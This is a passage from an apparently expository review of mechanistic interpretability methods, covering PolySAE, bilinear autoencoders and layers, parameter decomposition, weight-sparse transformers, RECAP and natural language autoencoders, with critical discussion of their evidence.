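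The Starbucks example is weaker evidence for PolySAE than it looks. On that token, the ordinary SAE has a latent whose top words are "Apple" and "Google". This is presumably a latent for companies, and so captures something relevant about Starbucks, although Koromilas and colleagues count it as a failure to represent the composed meaning.

They also ran a steering test, in which they added vectors to GPT-2's activations as it generated text and checked whether a target word became more likely. The test used 27 pairs of latents, with 12 prompts for each pair. Compared with no steering, PolySAE's vectors improved the target word's rank in 230 of the 324 cases and worsened it in three. They beat the ordinary SAE's vectors on 21 of the 27 pairs. In one example, GPT-2 had to name a controversial cross-border project. It wrote "Trans-Pacific Partnership" without steering, "Trans Mountain pipeline"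 with the ordinary SAE's vectors for Canada and oil, and "Keystone XL" with PolySAE's.

The vector added in this experiment was dᵢ + dⱼ, the sum of the two latents' own vectors. It did not include the pair's interaction vector, although the paper describes the method as steering with interaction directions. The experiment is decent evidence that PolySAE learns better individual directions on GPT-2, but it doesn't test the products.

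### What a reader has to keep track of

A toy case makes the cost easier to see. Suppose an activation has three numbers, for stars, coffee and companies. It is (1, 0, 0) on texts about stars, (0, 1, 0) on texts about coffee and (1, 1, 1) on "Starbucks". Two latents and one interaction reconstruct all three:

x̂ = z₁(1, 0, 0) + z₂(0, 1, 0) + z₁z₂(0, 0, 1)

An ordinary SAE can do the same with a third latent for companies, whose vector is (0, 0, 1). To explain each version, we would have to state the following:

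| | Two latents and an interaction | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| When each latent is active | 2 | 3 |
| Which vectors the decoder can add | 3 | 3 |
| Which latents multiply | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

So the interaction saves a latent but doesn't shorten the explanation. It also makes "star" harder to describe, because its contribution is (1, 0, 0) without coffee and (1, 0, 1) with it.

For a text about drinking coffee under the stars, with activation (1, 1, 0), the company latent correctly stays at zero, but the interaction still adds (0, 0, 1) because both of its latents are active. A decoder's output depends only on z, so PolySAE can distinguish composition from co-occurrence only if the encoder already gives the two cases different values. An ordinary SAE has the same limitation, which the Starbucks example was supposed to illustrate.

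Interactions look more promising where combinations follow a rule. The ending "-ers" combines with hundreds of words in roughly the same way, so a few shared directions might replace hundreds of separate latents. Names like Starbucks are the worst case, because you can't work out what the company is from stars and coffee.

At full size, 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples. Most of these never matter. Among the 10,000 most active latents, only 292,361 of some 50 million pairs had a non-negligible interaction, though that is still far more than the number of latents. On a single token with 64 active latents, a complete account of the reconstruction includes 64 individual contributions, 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples.

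Reading the 64 shared columns instead of the pairs would be hard, because the weight on each column is the square of a sum over all the latents, and nothing in training makes that sum sparse. The 3% increase in parameters is a poor measure of how much more there is to understand.

PolySAE also makes latents harder to edit. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, explains that adding D(z′ − z) to the original activation, where z′ is the edited code, changes a latent without mixing in reconstruction error. Removing "star" from an ordinary SAE's code always subtracts a multiple of the same vector. In PolySAE, it also removes the interactions between "star" and the other 63 active latents, so the direction of the edit differs from token to token.

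### Products of the activation itself

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, are interested in concepts that occupy a curve, a surface or a group of clusters in activation space. An ordinary SAE has to cover such a shape with several latents. Their latents are quadratic functions of the activation, and the simplest kind, called atomic, is a squared dot product:

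zᵢ = (wᵢ · x)²

A composite latent is a weighted sum of such squares:

zᵢ = Σ Cᵢⱼ(wⱼ · x)² = xᵀWᵢx, summed over j

For x = (3, 1), the squared projections onto the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 9 and 1. A composite latent that adds them has the value 10, the squared distance from the origin, so it is constant on any circle centred there. A latent that subtracts the second from the first has the value 8, and is large when x has a large component along the first direction and a small one along the second.

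The matrix Wᵢ fully determines how a latent responds. Its eigenvectors are the axes of an ellipsoid or hyperboloid, and its eigenvalues determine how quickly the latent's value changes along each axis. A researcher can calculate both from the weights without running any text, but still has to look at texts to find out what the shape represents.

The autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of products of every pair of entries in x, rather than x itself. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the matrices Wᵢ. For x = (3, 1), the rows of the table are (9, 3) and (3, 1). The vector −x has the same table, so the reconstruction loses the overall sign of the activation. This is convenient if a network uses w and −w for the same concept, but not if it uses them for opposite concepts. For activations of 1,024 numbers, the table has over a million entries, but training doesn't require building it,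 because the error depends only on the length of x, the similarities between the matrices Wᵢ, and z.

Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on Qwen3.5-0.8B: an atomic one, a composite one averaging about 16 squares per latent, and a quadratic one with no limit on mixing. Across the layers they tested, the quadratic version had the lowest error and the atomic version the highest. They take this as evidence that many concepts span several dimensions. However, each version is less restricted than the one before, so some improvement would be likely on almost any data. Low-dimensional shapes also appeared only when mixing was restricted. Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, while the quadratic latents consistently used many more.

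Comparing the error with that of an ordinary SAE takes a correction. If x and x̂ both have length 1 and the squared error between them is s, then x · x̂ = 1 − s/2, and the squared error between xxᵀ and x̂x̂ᵀ is

2 − 2(1 − s/2)² = 2s − s²/2

which is about twice s. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, applied this correction to an earlier design and found that it usually beat a TopK SAE with 50 active latents. The autoencoder they trained longest reached an error of 0.14 on the table of products, roughly what an SAE would get with an error of 0.07 on x. But bilinear latents have no cutoff and are rarely exactly zero, so the SAE was working under a much tighter limit. When Dooms and Gauderis tried a TopK cutoff on their own latents, they needed more than 500 active ones for a competitive error.

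They also estimated the lowest error that the same number of latents could reach on random inputs. The trained autoencoders had lower error, even with 64 times as many latents as activation dimensions. This is a useful null test, and it suggests that the autoencoders found real regularities in the activations.

The pictures are another reason to credit the activations with some of the structure, because they are linear projections, which can't bend a straight line into a circle. In one from Qwen3.5, instances of "drug" lie between coffee, smoking and alcohol. In another, references to the USA form small clusters around the separate tokens of "U.S.". The pictures can still mislead, since plotting only the strongest activations may leave a gap that isn't there in the full data. Dooms and Gauderis also chose their first set from about 50 candidates. They found nonlinear structure in roughly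 half, and most concepts looked mainly linear.

### The same subspace, different dictionaries

Because bilinear autoencoders are linear in xxᵀ, researchers can compare two of them exactly from their weights. Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, then matched their latents as closely as possible. Individual latents were only 15–50% similar, but the overall subspace, meaning the part of the table of products that the autoencoder preserves, was more than 90% similar when the penalties were close. Between atomic, composite and quadratic versions, individual latents were even less similar, while the subspaces remained highly similar. In the earlier experiments, autoencoders that differed only in their random seed had an overall similarity above 99%.

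The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe the point (3, 1) with the numbers 3 and 1. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) describe it with 2.6 and −1.8. Both pairs preserve the point perfectly, but a person who labelled the vectors would explain the point differently for each pair.

The result suggests that the target and the autoencoder share credit for the explanation. The target's activations largely determine which second-order patterns the autoencoder preserves, but the penalty and architecture strongly affect how it divides them into latents. If a labeled latent disappears under a slightly different penalty, we shouldn't treat it as part of the target without further evidence. Dooms and colleagues similarly conclude that it matters less which decomposition is true than which is interpretable at a competitive error.

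That goes a little too far, because interventions might still show that the target uses one decomposition and not another. A stable subspace also isn't necessarily important, since any two explainers that reconstruct well must preserve the patterns with the most variance, whether or not later layers use them. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding those patterns, is almost perfectly reproducible but usually hard to interpret. Dooms and colleagues haven't yet tested their latents by intervention, and they call this the most useful next step.

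### Do the target's features interact?

An experiment on ordinary SAEs comes closest to answering this. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active latents on a prompt, removed different subsets of them from the target's activation, and left everything else in place, including the reconstruction error. Then they measured how the target's behaviour changed. For two latents, the interaction is

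g(both) − g(first only) − g(second only) + g(neither)

where g is the measured behaviour with those latents present. If some answer scores 0 with neither latent, 0.5 with "star", 2 with "coffee" and 4 with both, the interaction is 1.5.

The experiments covered six behaviours in each of three models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Adding up the latents' individual effects already predicted most of the results. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, this left 2.2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12% with random rotations of the latents' vectors. The learned latents did better than the rotations in all 18 settings, so the additive description isn't just a property of the space the latents span.

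Pairwise terms still helped in all 18 settings. They raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects on new subsets from 0.978 to 0.996. They also beat an equal number of randomly chosen three-way terms, a control included in case any extra terms would improve the fit. Interactions were much larger for steering. When the researchers combined 16 published steering vectors in Llama, individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39%.

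So the target's features do interact, but this doesn't show that PolySAE's decoder is right. In these experiments the latents' vectors add up at the layer where the SAE sits, and the interactions arise in later computation. PolySAE's decoder instead models the activation at that layer as already containing a product. Some of the measured interaction may also come from the size of the edits, since halving them made the effects more additive in eight of nine settings. A better fit didn't make the effects easier to predict either. Across six SAEs for Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no relationship with how often the additive prediction got the direction of an effect wrong.

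For PolySAE, the test would be to subtract only the interaction vector for "star" and "coffee" from the target's activation on "Starbucks", leaving both latents' own vectors and the reconstruction error unchanged. If the interaction reflects structure in the target, the target should get worse at recalling facts about the company but not facts about stars or coffee. Subtracting random vectors of the same length, or interaction vectors from unrelated pairs, should cause less of this selective damage. If it causes just as much, the interaction term is probably just giving the decoder extra capacity.

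Even a success would not rule out that the vector is an ordinary Starbucks direction that a third latent could have found. To credit the multiplication itself, researchers would have to show on new texts that the activation's component along this direction rises and falls with the product of the two latents. They could read the products directly from the weights only if the target model had bilinear layers of its own.

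## Reading the model's own weights: bilinear layers and parameter decomposition

Bilinear layers let researchers calculate a model's interactions exactly, without training a second model. Parameter decomposition aims for some of the same benefit in ordinary models by splitting their weight matrices into simpler pieces. Neither approach fully settles who gets credit for the explanation. Its parts come from the target model's own weights, but a weight matrix has no natural divisions, so researchers still have to choose how to divide it.

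### A layer made of products

In an ordinary MLP, each neuron's effect on the output goes through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, so we can't work it out without knowing the input. A bilinear layer uses multiplication instead:

h(x) = (Lx) ⊙ (Rx)

Here L and R are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and a third matrix P turns h(x) into the layer's output. Many current language models use a gated layer that differs only in that one of the two factors first passes through a nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues left that function out in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024).

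To explain the layer, they pick a direction u in its output, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5. Every entry of h(x) is a product of two weighted sums of the inputs, so the output along u is a sum of products of pairs of inputs:

u · Ph(x) = xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ · x)², summed over i

The symmetric matrix Q, which depends only on the weights and u, contains the contribution of each pair of inputs. Its eigenvectors vᵢ are orthogonal, and each eigenvalue λᵢ gives the weight and sign of the squared projection onto vᵢ. This decomposition is exact for every input, and finding the eigenvectors takes no data. Latents in a bilinear autoencoder have the same form, but they come from training a second model.

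As a toy example, let x₁ be the strength of a negative word such as "bad" and x₂ the strength of a negation such as "not". The layer has one hidden unit, with L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1), so its output is x₁x₂. The rows of Q are (0, ½) and (½, 0). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½, which gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For x = (2, 0), a negative word without a negation, the two terms are 1 and −1, so the output is 0. For x = (2, 2), they are 4 and 0, so the output is 4.

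Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. An output latent that promotes words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation depends on products of negation latents and negative-sentiment latents. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, and their eigenvectors alone predict the latent's value with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers cherry-picked this circuit, but in larger models two eigenvectors also approximated most output latents well, with a correlation above 0.75 when the latent was active.

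The example also shows that an exact decomposition needn't be the most readable one. The same weights can be described as "negative word times negation" or as a difference of two squares in which each eigenvector mixes the two properties, and the first description is easier to understand. Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning.

Their clearest results are on images of handwritten digits. The leading eigenvectors for a digit look like its strokes, and keeping only a handful per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In a network trained without added noise, some eigenvectors also relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image. The researchers used these eigenvectors to construct, by hand and without running the network, edge patterns that made it misread digits. This is good evidence for the method, because the patterns were derived from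 the weights alone and changed the network's behaviour as predicted.

Switching to bilinear layers raises the loss only slightly at small scale. Language models with bilinear layers and about 30 million parameters reached a loss of 1.337. Versions with the common SwiGLU layer reached 1.321 after the same number of passes through the data, and 1.336 after the same training time. The researchers also converted TinyLlama, an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, by gradually removing the nonlinear function during 400 million tokens of further training. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the conversion, and the gap was still shrinking.

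A digit classifier has an obvious output direction u for each digit, but the middle layers of a language model don't have obvious output directions, so Pearce and colleagues took theirs from SAEs. They trained five SAEs on the same layer, each for twice as long as the one before, and checked how well two eigenvectors predicted the latents. The average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the SAEs' reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The target model's weights were the same throughout, so how simple they looked depended heavily on the explainer, and the explainer's fidelity score barely reflected the difference.

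### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition leaves the target unchanged. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

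W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ, summed over the subcomponents c

A subcomponent measures how far the input points along v_c and adds that multiple of u_c to the output. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. The target model's attention and nonlinear functions stay in place, so the result is the original model when every piece is switched on. A transcoder instead replaces the MLP with a different kind of function.

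A matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways, just as different dictionaries can describe the same activations. VPD looks for a sum in which the model needs only a few subcomponents on any given input. The resulting decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

A second trained network, the causal importance function, decides which ones a token needs. It gives each subcomponent a value g between 0 and 1 at each token, and VPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

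m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on whatever r is. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent may be on, off or in between. Training pushes the g values towards zero while requiring the masked model to give the same output as the original. Some of the r values are random. Others come from an adversary, which uses gradient ascent to find the values that damage the output most.

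### Could the importance network supply the answer?

The importance network is itself a large explainer, an eight-layer transformer that receives the inputs to all 24 decomposed matrices. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, nearly twenty times the number of weights it helps to explain. It also has access to later tokens, including the next word that the target is trained to predict. This access is legitimate, since an earlier token may matter only because of something that comes after it. But a network like this could also compute the target's output and then choose subcomponents that produce it, much as L2X's selector did with pixels.

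Suppose the target model has a single weight of 2 that it uses on every text. A bad decomposition could split this weight into 2, 2 and −2, and the importance network could mark only the first part as important on texts about cooking and only the second on texts about law. The three parts add up to 2, and keeping just the marked part always gives the right output. A reader would wrongly conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for cooking and law.

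The adversary prevents this because, on a cooking text, it can switch the second part back on and leave the third off, which gives a weight of 4. More generally, the important parts have to produce the right output whatever happens to the rest, so the network can't convey an answer by leaving particular parts out. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version of the trick, with a separate made-up part for every training text, which would reconstruct every training output perfectly but would only be a lookup table. They also report that near-perfect reconstruction is trivial if training uses the importance values as masks.

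How much this rules out depends on how hard the adversary searches. For evaluation, the researchers start a fresh adversary that has to use the same r values for every text in a batch of 128, so it can't exploit the quirks of a single text. They measure the damage as the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, where 0 is a perfect match:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
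|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would score below 11. So a longer search does find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that completely ruin the output. The evaluation is evidence against flaws that a short search would expose, but it can't rule out that the importance network adds hidden information.

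Bushnaq and colleagues answer that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. If a model stores many circuits in superposition, the inactive ones add small errors of both signs that mostly cancel. An unrestricted adversary could break even a correct decomposition by removing only the negative errors. This is a fair point, but they admit they don't know how much robustness is enough.

### Transcoders under three counts

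The researchers also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, replaced all four MLP layers at once, and compared the increase in loss at equal sparsity. One active latent isn't obviously equivalent to one active subcomponent, so they counted in three ways:

- active latents per layer, against active subcomponents per weight matrix
- active parts per reconstructed MLP, which allows for the two matrices in each MLP and for cross-layer latents that write to several layers
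- the total number of parameters in the active parts

VPD had the smaller loss increase under all three. However, VPD's training was closer to this test, because VPD is trained on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders are trained to reproduce each layer.

When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's general advantage disappeared. Some of these transcoders learned from the original model's activations, and others from activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD, with the best result where a transcoder's training matched the test:

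| Explainer | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A transcoder that had learned only what its MLP does would score about the same in both columns. These transcoders had also learned to compensate for one another's errors, or to rely on there being none, so part of their fit depended on how the explainer's parts were combined. VPD fits less well than the best transcoders but doesn't have this dependence.

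All three counts leave out the network that selects the active parts. A transcoder selects its latents with one matrix and a threshold, while VPD uses a transformer much larger than the target model. Two explanations with the same number of active parts can therefore differ enormously in how hard it is to explain why those parts are active.

### What the explainer still decides

Some of VPD's results suggest that its parts reflect structure in the target model. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the latents they had, and 57% of the latents in a small per-layer transcoder matched more than one latent in a larger version. The equivalent figure for VPD was 2.7%.

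VPD can also decompose attention, which the transcoder graphs for Claude had to freeze. In the second layer, two subcomponents acting across several attention heads make the model attend to recent tokens. Removing one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other subcomponents had little effect. In another experiment, the researchers edited a subcomponent that matters when the model completes emoticons, adding the vector that promotes the letter "o". The model then wrote "o" more often there. They chose this example because it looked easy, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. Still, both experiments intervened on the target model's own weights and had roughly the predicted effect.

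But a different random seed produces rather different parts. The researchers matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the u vectors, 0.52 for the v vectors and only 0.28 for the complete rank-one matrices. Before training these figures were 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01, so the trained runs do agree to some extent. Per-layer transcoders reached 0.81 with their usual training, but only 0.44 when trained on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a space of equally faithful decompositions. If so, finding a subcomponent in the target's weights isn't enough to credit the target with that particular decomposition.

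Grouping and labelling the subcomponents add further choices. A mechanism can span several matrices, so the researchers have a method for clustering subcomponents that are often important together. They didn't carefully tune the setting that controls how readily it merges them, and most of their analyses skip clustering. The labels come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which receives up to 30 text excerpts per subcomponent. Its labels seem to have missed the role of position for two subcomponents that mainly respond to the tokens just after the start of a text.

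A list of important subcomponents also doesn't explain how they combine. They combine inside the MLP's neurons, and VPD leaves the neurons' nonlinear functions as they are. The researchers' graphs show how strongly one part influences another but don't give the function that connects them, whereas a bilinear layer makes that function available. VPD also relies on circuits being idle some of the time. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers guesses that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

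### Training most of the weights to zero

When ordinary training leaves a model's parts hard to choose, a developer could train the model to have clearer ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has very few connections.

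They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, freezing everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark using nine connections. An early neuron detects an opening quote and another distinguishes single from double quotes. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string.

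Another circuit detects whether a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. If that is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to treat a nested list as flat. The researchers tested this on the complete model, and it failed on longer lists. As with the edge patterns for the bilinear digit classifier, the explanation correctly predicted behavior on new inputs, which a circuit that only matched the original outputs would not be expected to do.

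The search for circuits uses learned masks, but each task has one mask for all its inputs, so the mask can't encode the answer for a particular string the way a selector can. Bushnaq and colleagues object to mask-based methods in general because these methods usually check one combination of removals and not the worst one.

Weight sparsity reduces efficiency far more than bilinear layers do. Gao and colleagues call their weight-sparse models extremely inefficient to train and deploy, and think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers haven't managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Individual weights do seem easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*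 (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it, with an encoder and decoder at each stage to translate between the two models' activations. They note that each encoder-decoder pair amounts to an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The results are preliminary, and the approach brings back a second model, which might produce the dense model's outputs through a different computation.

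### Training content to stay readable

A less demanding option is to make only selected information readable. Dingeto first tried training the target to bring its activations closer to an explainer's reconstructions of them. This destroyed readable content at every strength he tested, although the model predicted text as well as before. Reconstructions can look better after this training because the activations contain less to reconstruct.

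His alternative, RECAP, gives the target an outside standard. Linear predictors, or heads, read the activations at one layer and predict facts that the experimenter already knows. The target and the heads train together on

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × head loss

where w sets the weight of the second term. Since the heads could develop a convention with the target, Dingeto never uses them to measure success. He fits new linear probes after training instead.

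The first tests used small transformers trained on template stories, in which the name, place and object come before the layer's reading point and the ending comes after it. Fresh probes recovered the supervised facts with 100% accuracy in all five runs, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001. The heads learned nothing about facts that came after the reading point, which is the correct result.

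For Pythia-160M, the heads predicted which words from a fixed list had appeared in the last 64 tokens. The score is AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a passage containing the word above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. With 64 words on the list, newly trained probes scored 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 for a model without the heads. The loss rose by 0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero across three seeds.

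With 512 words, the first version of RECAP appeared to work because the heads reached a low training loss, but fresh probes showed that nothing had become more readable. Most of the words were rare, and a head that always predicts "absent" for a word found in one passage out of a hundred is right 99% of the time. Giving more weight to the rare positive cases brought the fresh probes back to 0.97–0.99, but the language-modelling loss then rose by 0.14–0.20. This is a much larger increase, presumably because the model had to fit 512 words into an activation of 768 numbers.

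Most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps when training continued without the heads. Applying the head loss every tenth step preserved much of it.

In RECAP the experimenter chooses and labels the content before training, so the meaning of a direction is not in dispute. But the target model may not use that content. Replacing the activation at the supervised layer barely changed the model's behaviour, and Dingeto warns that a model could route its computation around the part the heads read.

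## Natural language autoencoders: how they work and what training improves

RECAP requires auditors to choose the facts in advance, which they often can't do. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this requirement by describing an activation in plain English without a list of topics. It is also much more expressive than an SAE or a transcoder, because its verbalizer and reconstructor are both language models that start from the target model's weights.

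### Activation oracles

An earlier kind of text-writing explainer, the activation oracle, answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained oracles on questions with known answers. Some questions asked how the target model would behave after receiving an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. The oracles also answered yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether the sentiment was positive, and wrote out the text just before or after an activation.

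Training an oracle involves comparing its answer with a known one, with no reconstructor to test whether the answer is enough to rebuild the activation. This rewards correct answers directly, but researchers can only train an oracle on questions whose answers they already know. The oracle can also take its answer from the question. If asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian, it might say yes just because the question suggests it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles for Qwen3 models were often vague, and that many of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation.

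### From activation to text and back

An NLA gets no question. It produces and scores an explanation in four steps:

1. The frozen target reads a text, and the researcher takes the activation h at one token and one layer, then scales it to length 1. For the Claude models, the layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer, a full copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token. A multiple of h replaces the numbers that would normally represent this token at the input.
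3. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, less than 500 tokens in total. It never receives the original text.
4. The reconstructor, a copy of the target that stops at the layer h came from, reads only these passages. A learned matrix and a constant vector turn its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², over activations h and explanations z drawn from V(z | h)

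Here V(z | h) is the probability that the verbalizer writes z given h, and R(z) is the reconstruction. FVE is calculated from L as it is for an SAE.

### The head start from Claude's summaries

Starting from unmodified copies of the target didn't work. The verbalizer had never received a late-layer activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. In some early runs the text became garbled even though FVE rose.

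Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what comes before the cut. They prompt Claude for the four or five features a language model would use to predict the next words. For a passage about arrests at the Korean court that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the name "Joseon Dynasty" had to be completed and that an account of the next day's cabinet meeting would follow. They then train the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

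Claude writes these summaries from the text, without access to the activation, so the verbalizer begins by imitating another model's guesses about what the target is processing.

After the warm start, training uses no more summaries. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely. If three explanations of the Texas activation lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the update raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the last, whether or not either is true. On the same batch, the reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step towards the correct activations.

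To keep the text fluent, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add a penalty to the verbalizer's objective:

β × average of log [V(z | h) / V₀(z | h)], over explanations z that the verbalizer now writes

V₀ is the verbalizer after the warm start, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A wording whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 adds log 4, or about 1.4, to the penalty before β is applied. The verbalizer can still move away from its starting style, but only where the gain in reconstruction outweighs the penalty. The short paragraphs with bold headings that Claude used in its summaries persist through training.

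Each tenfold increase in training steps raises FVE by about the same amount. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors.

Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently developed much the same method for Qwen3-8B. His warm start used oracle-style questions and the prediction of nearby words instead of summaries. He reports a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between original and reconstructed activations. This isn't comparable with the FVE figures for Claude, although the number is similar to the top of their range. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.8 means a squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the mean activation has length 0.6, the total variance is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and FVE is 1 − 0.4/0.64, or about 0.38.

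Chalnev's explanations were specific enough to pick out the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but they could still get details wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the explanation described Sarah giving away marbles.

### What improves along with reconstruction

A better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more informative text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explanations on five tasks with known answers. In one, a grader classifies the original text after reading only the explanation. Others involve hints in multiple-choice questions and whether ethical concerns influenced an assistant's answer. Scores rose with FVE for all three Claude models.

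Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on classification. Reinforcement learning typically doubles FVE, so most of the improvement in fit evidently reflects information the classification task doesn't measure. Comparing FVE between models is misleading, since the Opus NLA had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five tasks.

A language model that just read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The tasks can therefore show that explanations carry more information as training goes on, but not that the explanations reveal anything beyond the input.

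In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked whether the added information goes beyond the general topic. They retrained NLAs for three open models and had a judge answer questions about a text from its explanation. Then they gave the judge the explanation of a closely related text for which the correct answer is different. For example, the two texts could be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question could be who lent the book. The score is the logarithm of the correct answer's probability under the original text's explanation divided by its probability under the other explanation. An explanation that mentions only the loan of a book scores zero.

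After the warm start, the three models averaged about 0.6–1.1. Within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the averages rose to 1.2–2.4, so the right explanation made the correct answer roughly 3 to 11 times more probable, up from 2 to 3 times. This rise is better evidence than the three points on classification, because naming the topic can't produce it and this phase added no new summaries. But unsupported claims also became more common over the same period.

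### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked individual explanations in other ways. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation at the line break, before the model writes the second line, mentions rabbits repeatedly. This suggests that the model has already planned the rhyme, as earlier research found for Haiku 3.5.

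They edited the explanation so that every rabbit became a mouse, "habit" became "house" and carrots became cheese. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference to the target's activation:

Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. At 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

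The reconstruction score only compares vectors. This experiment also shows that the target's later layers respond to the direction that the reconstructor associates with the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the explanation correctly described the original activation, because the reconstructor can turn any text into a vector. The edited explanation used the word "mouse" many times, so Δ may have only made the model more likely to write about mice. A useful control would be to make the same edit in an explanation of an unrelated activation and see whether the resulting vector changes the rhyme as often.

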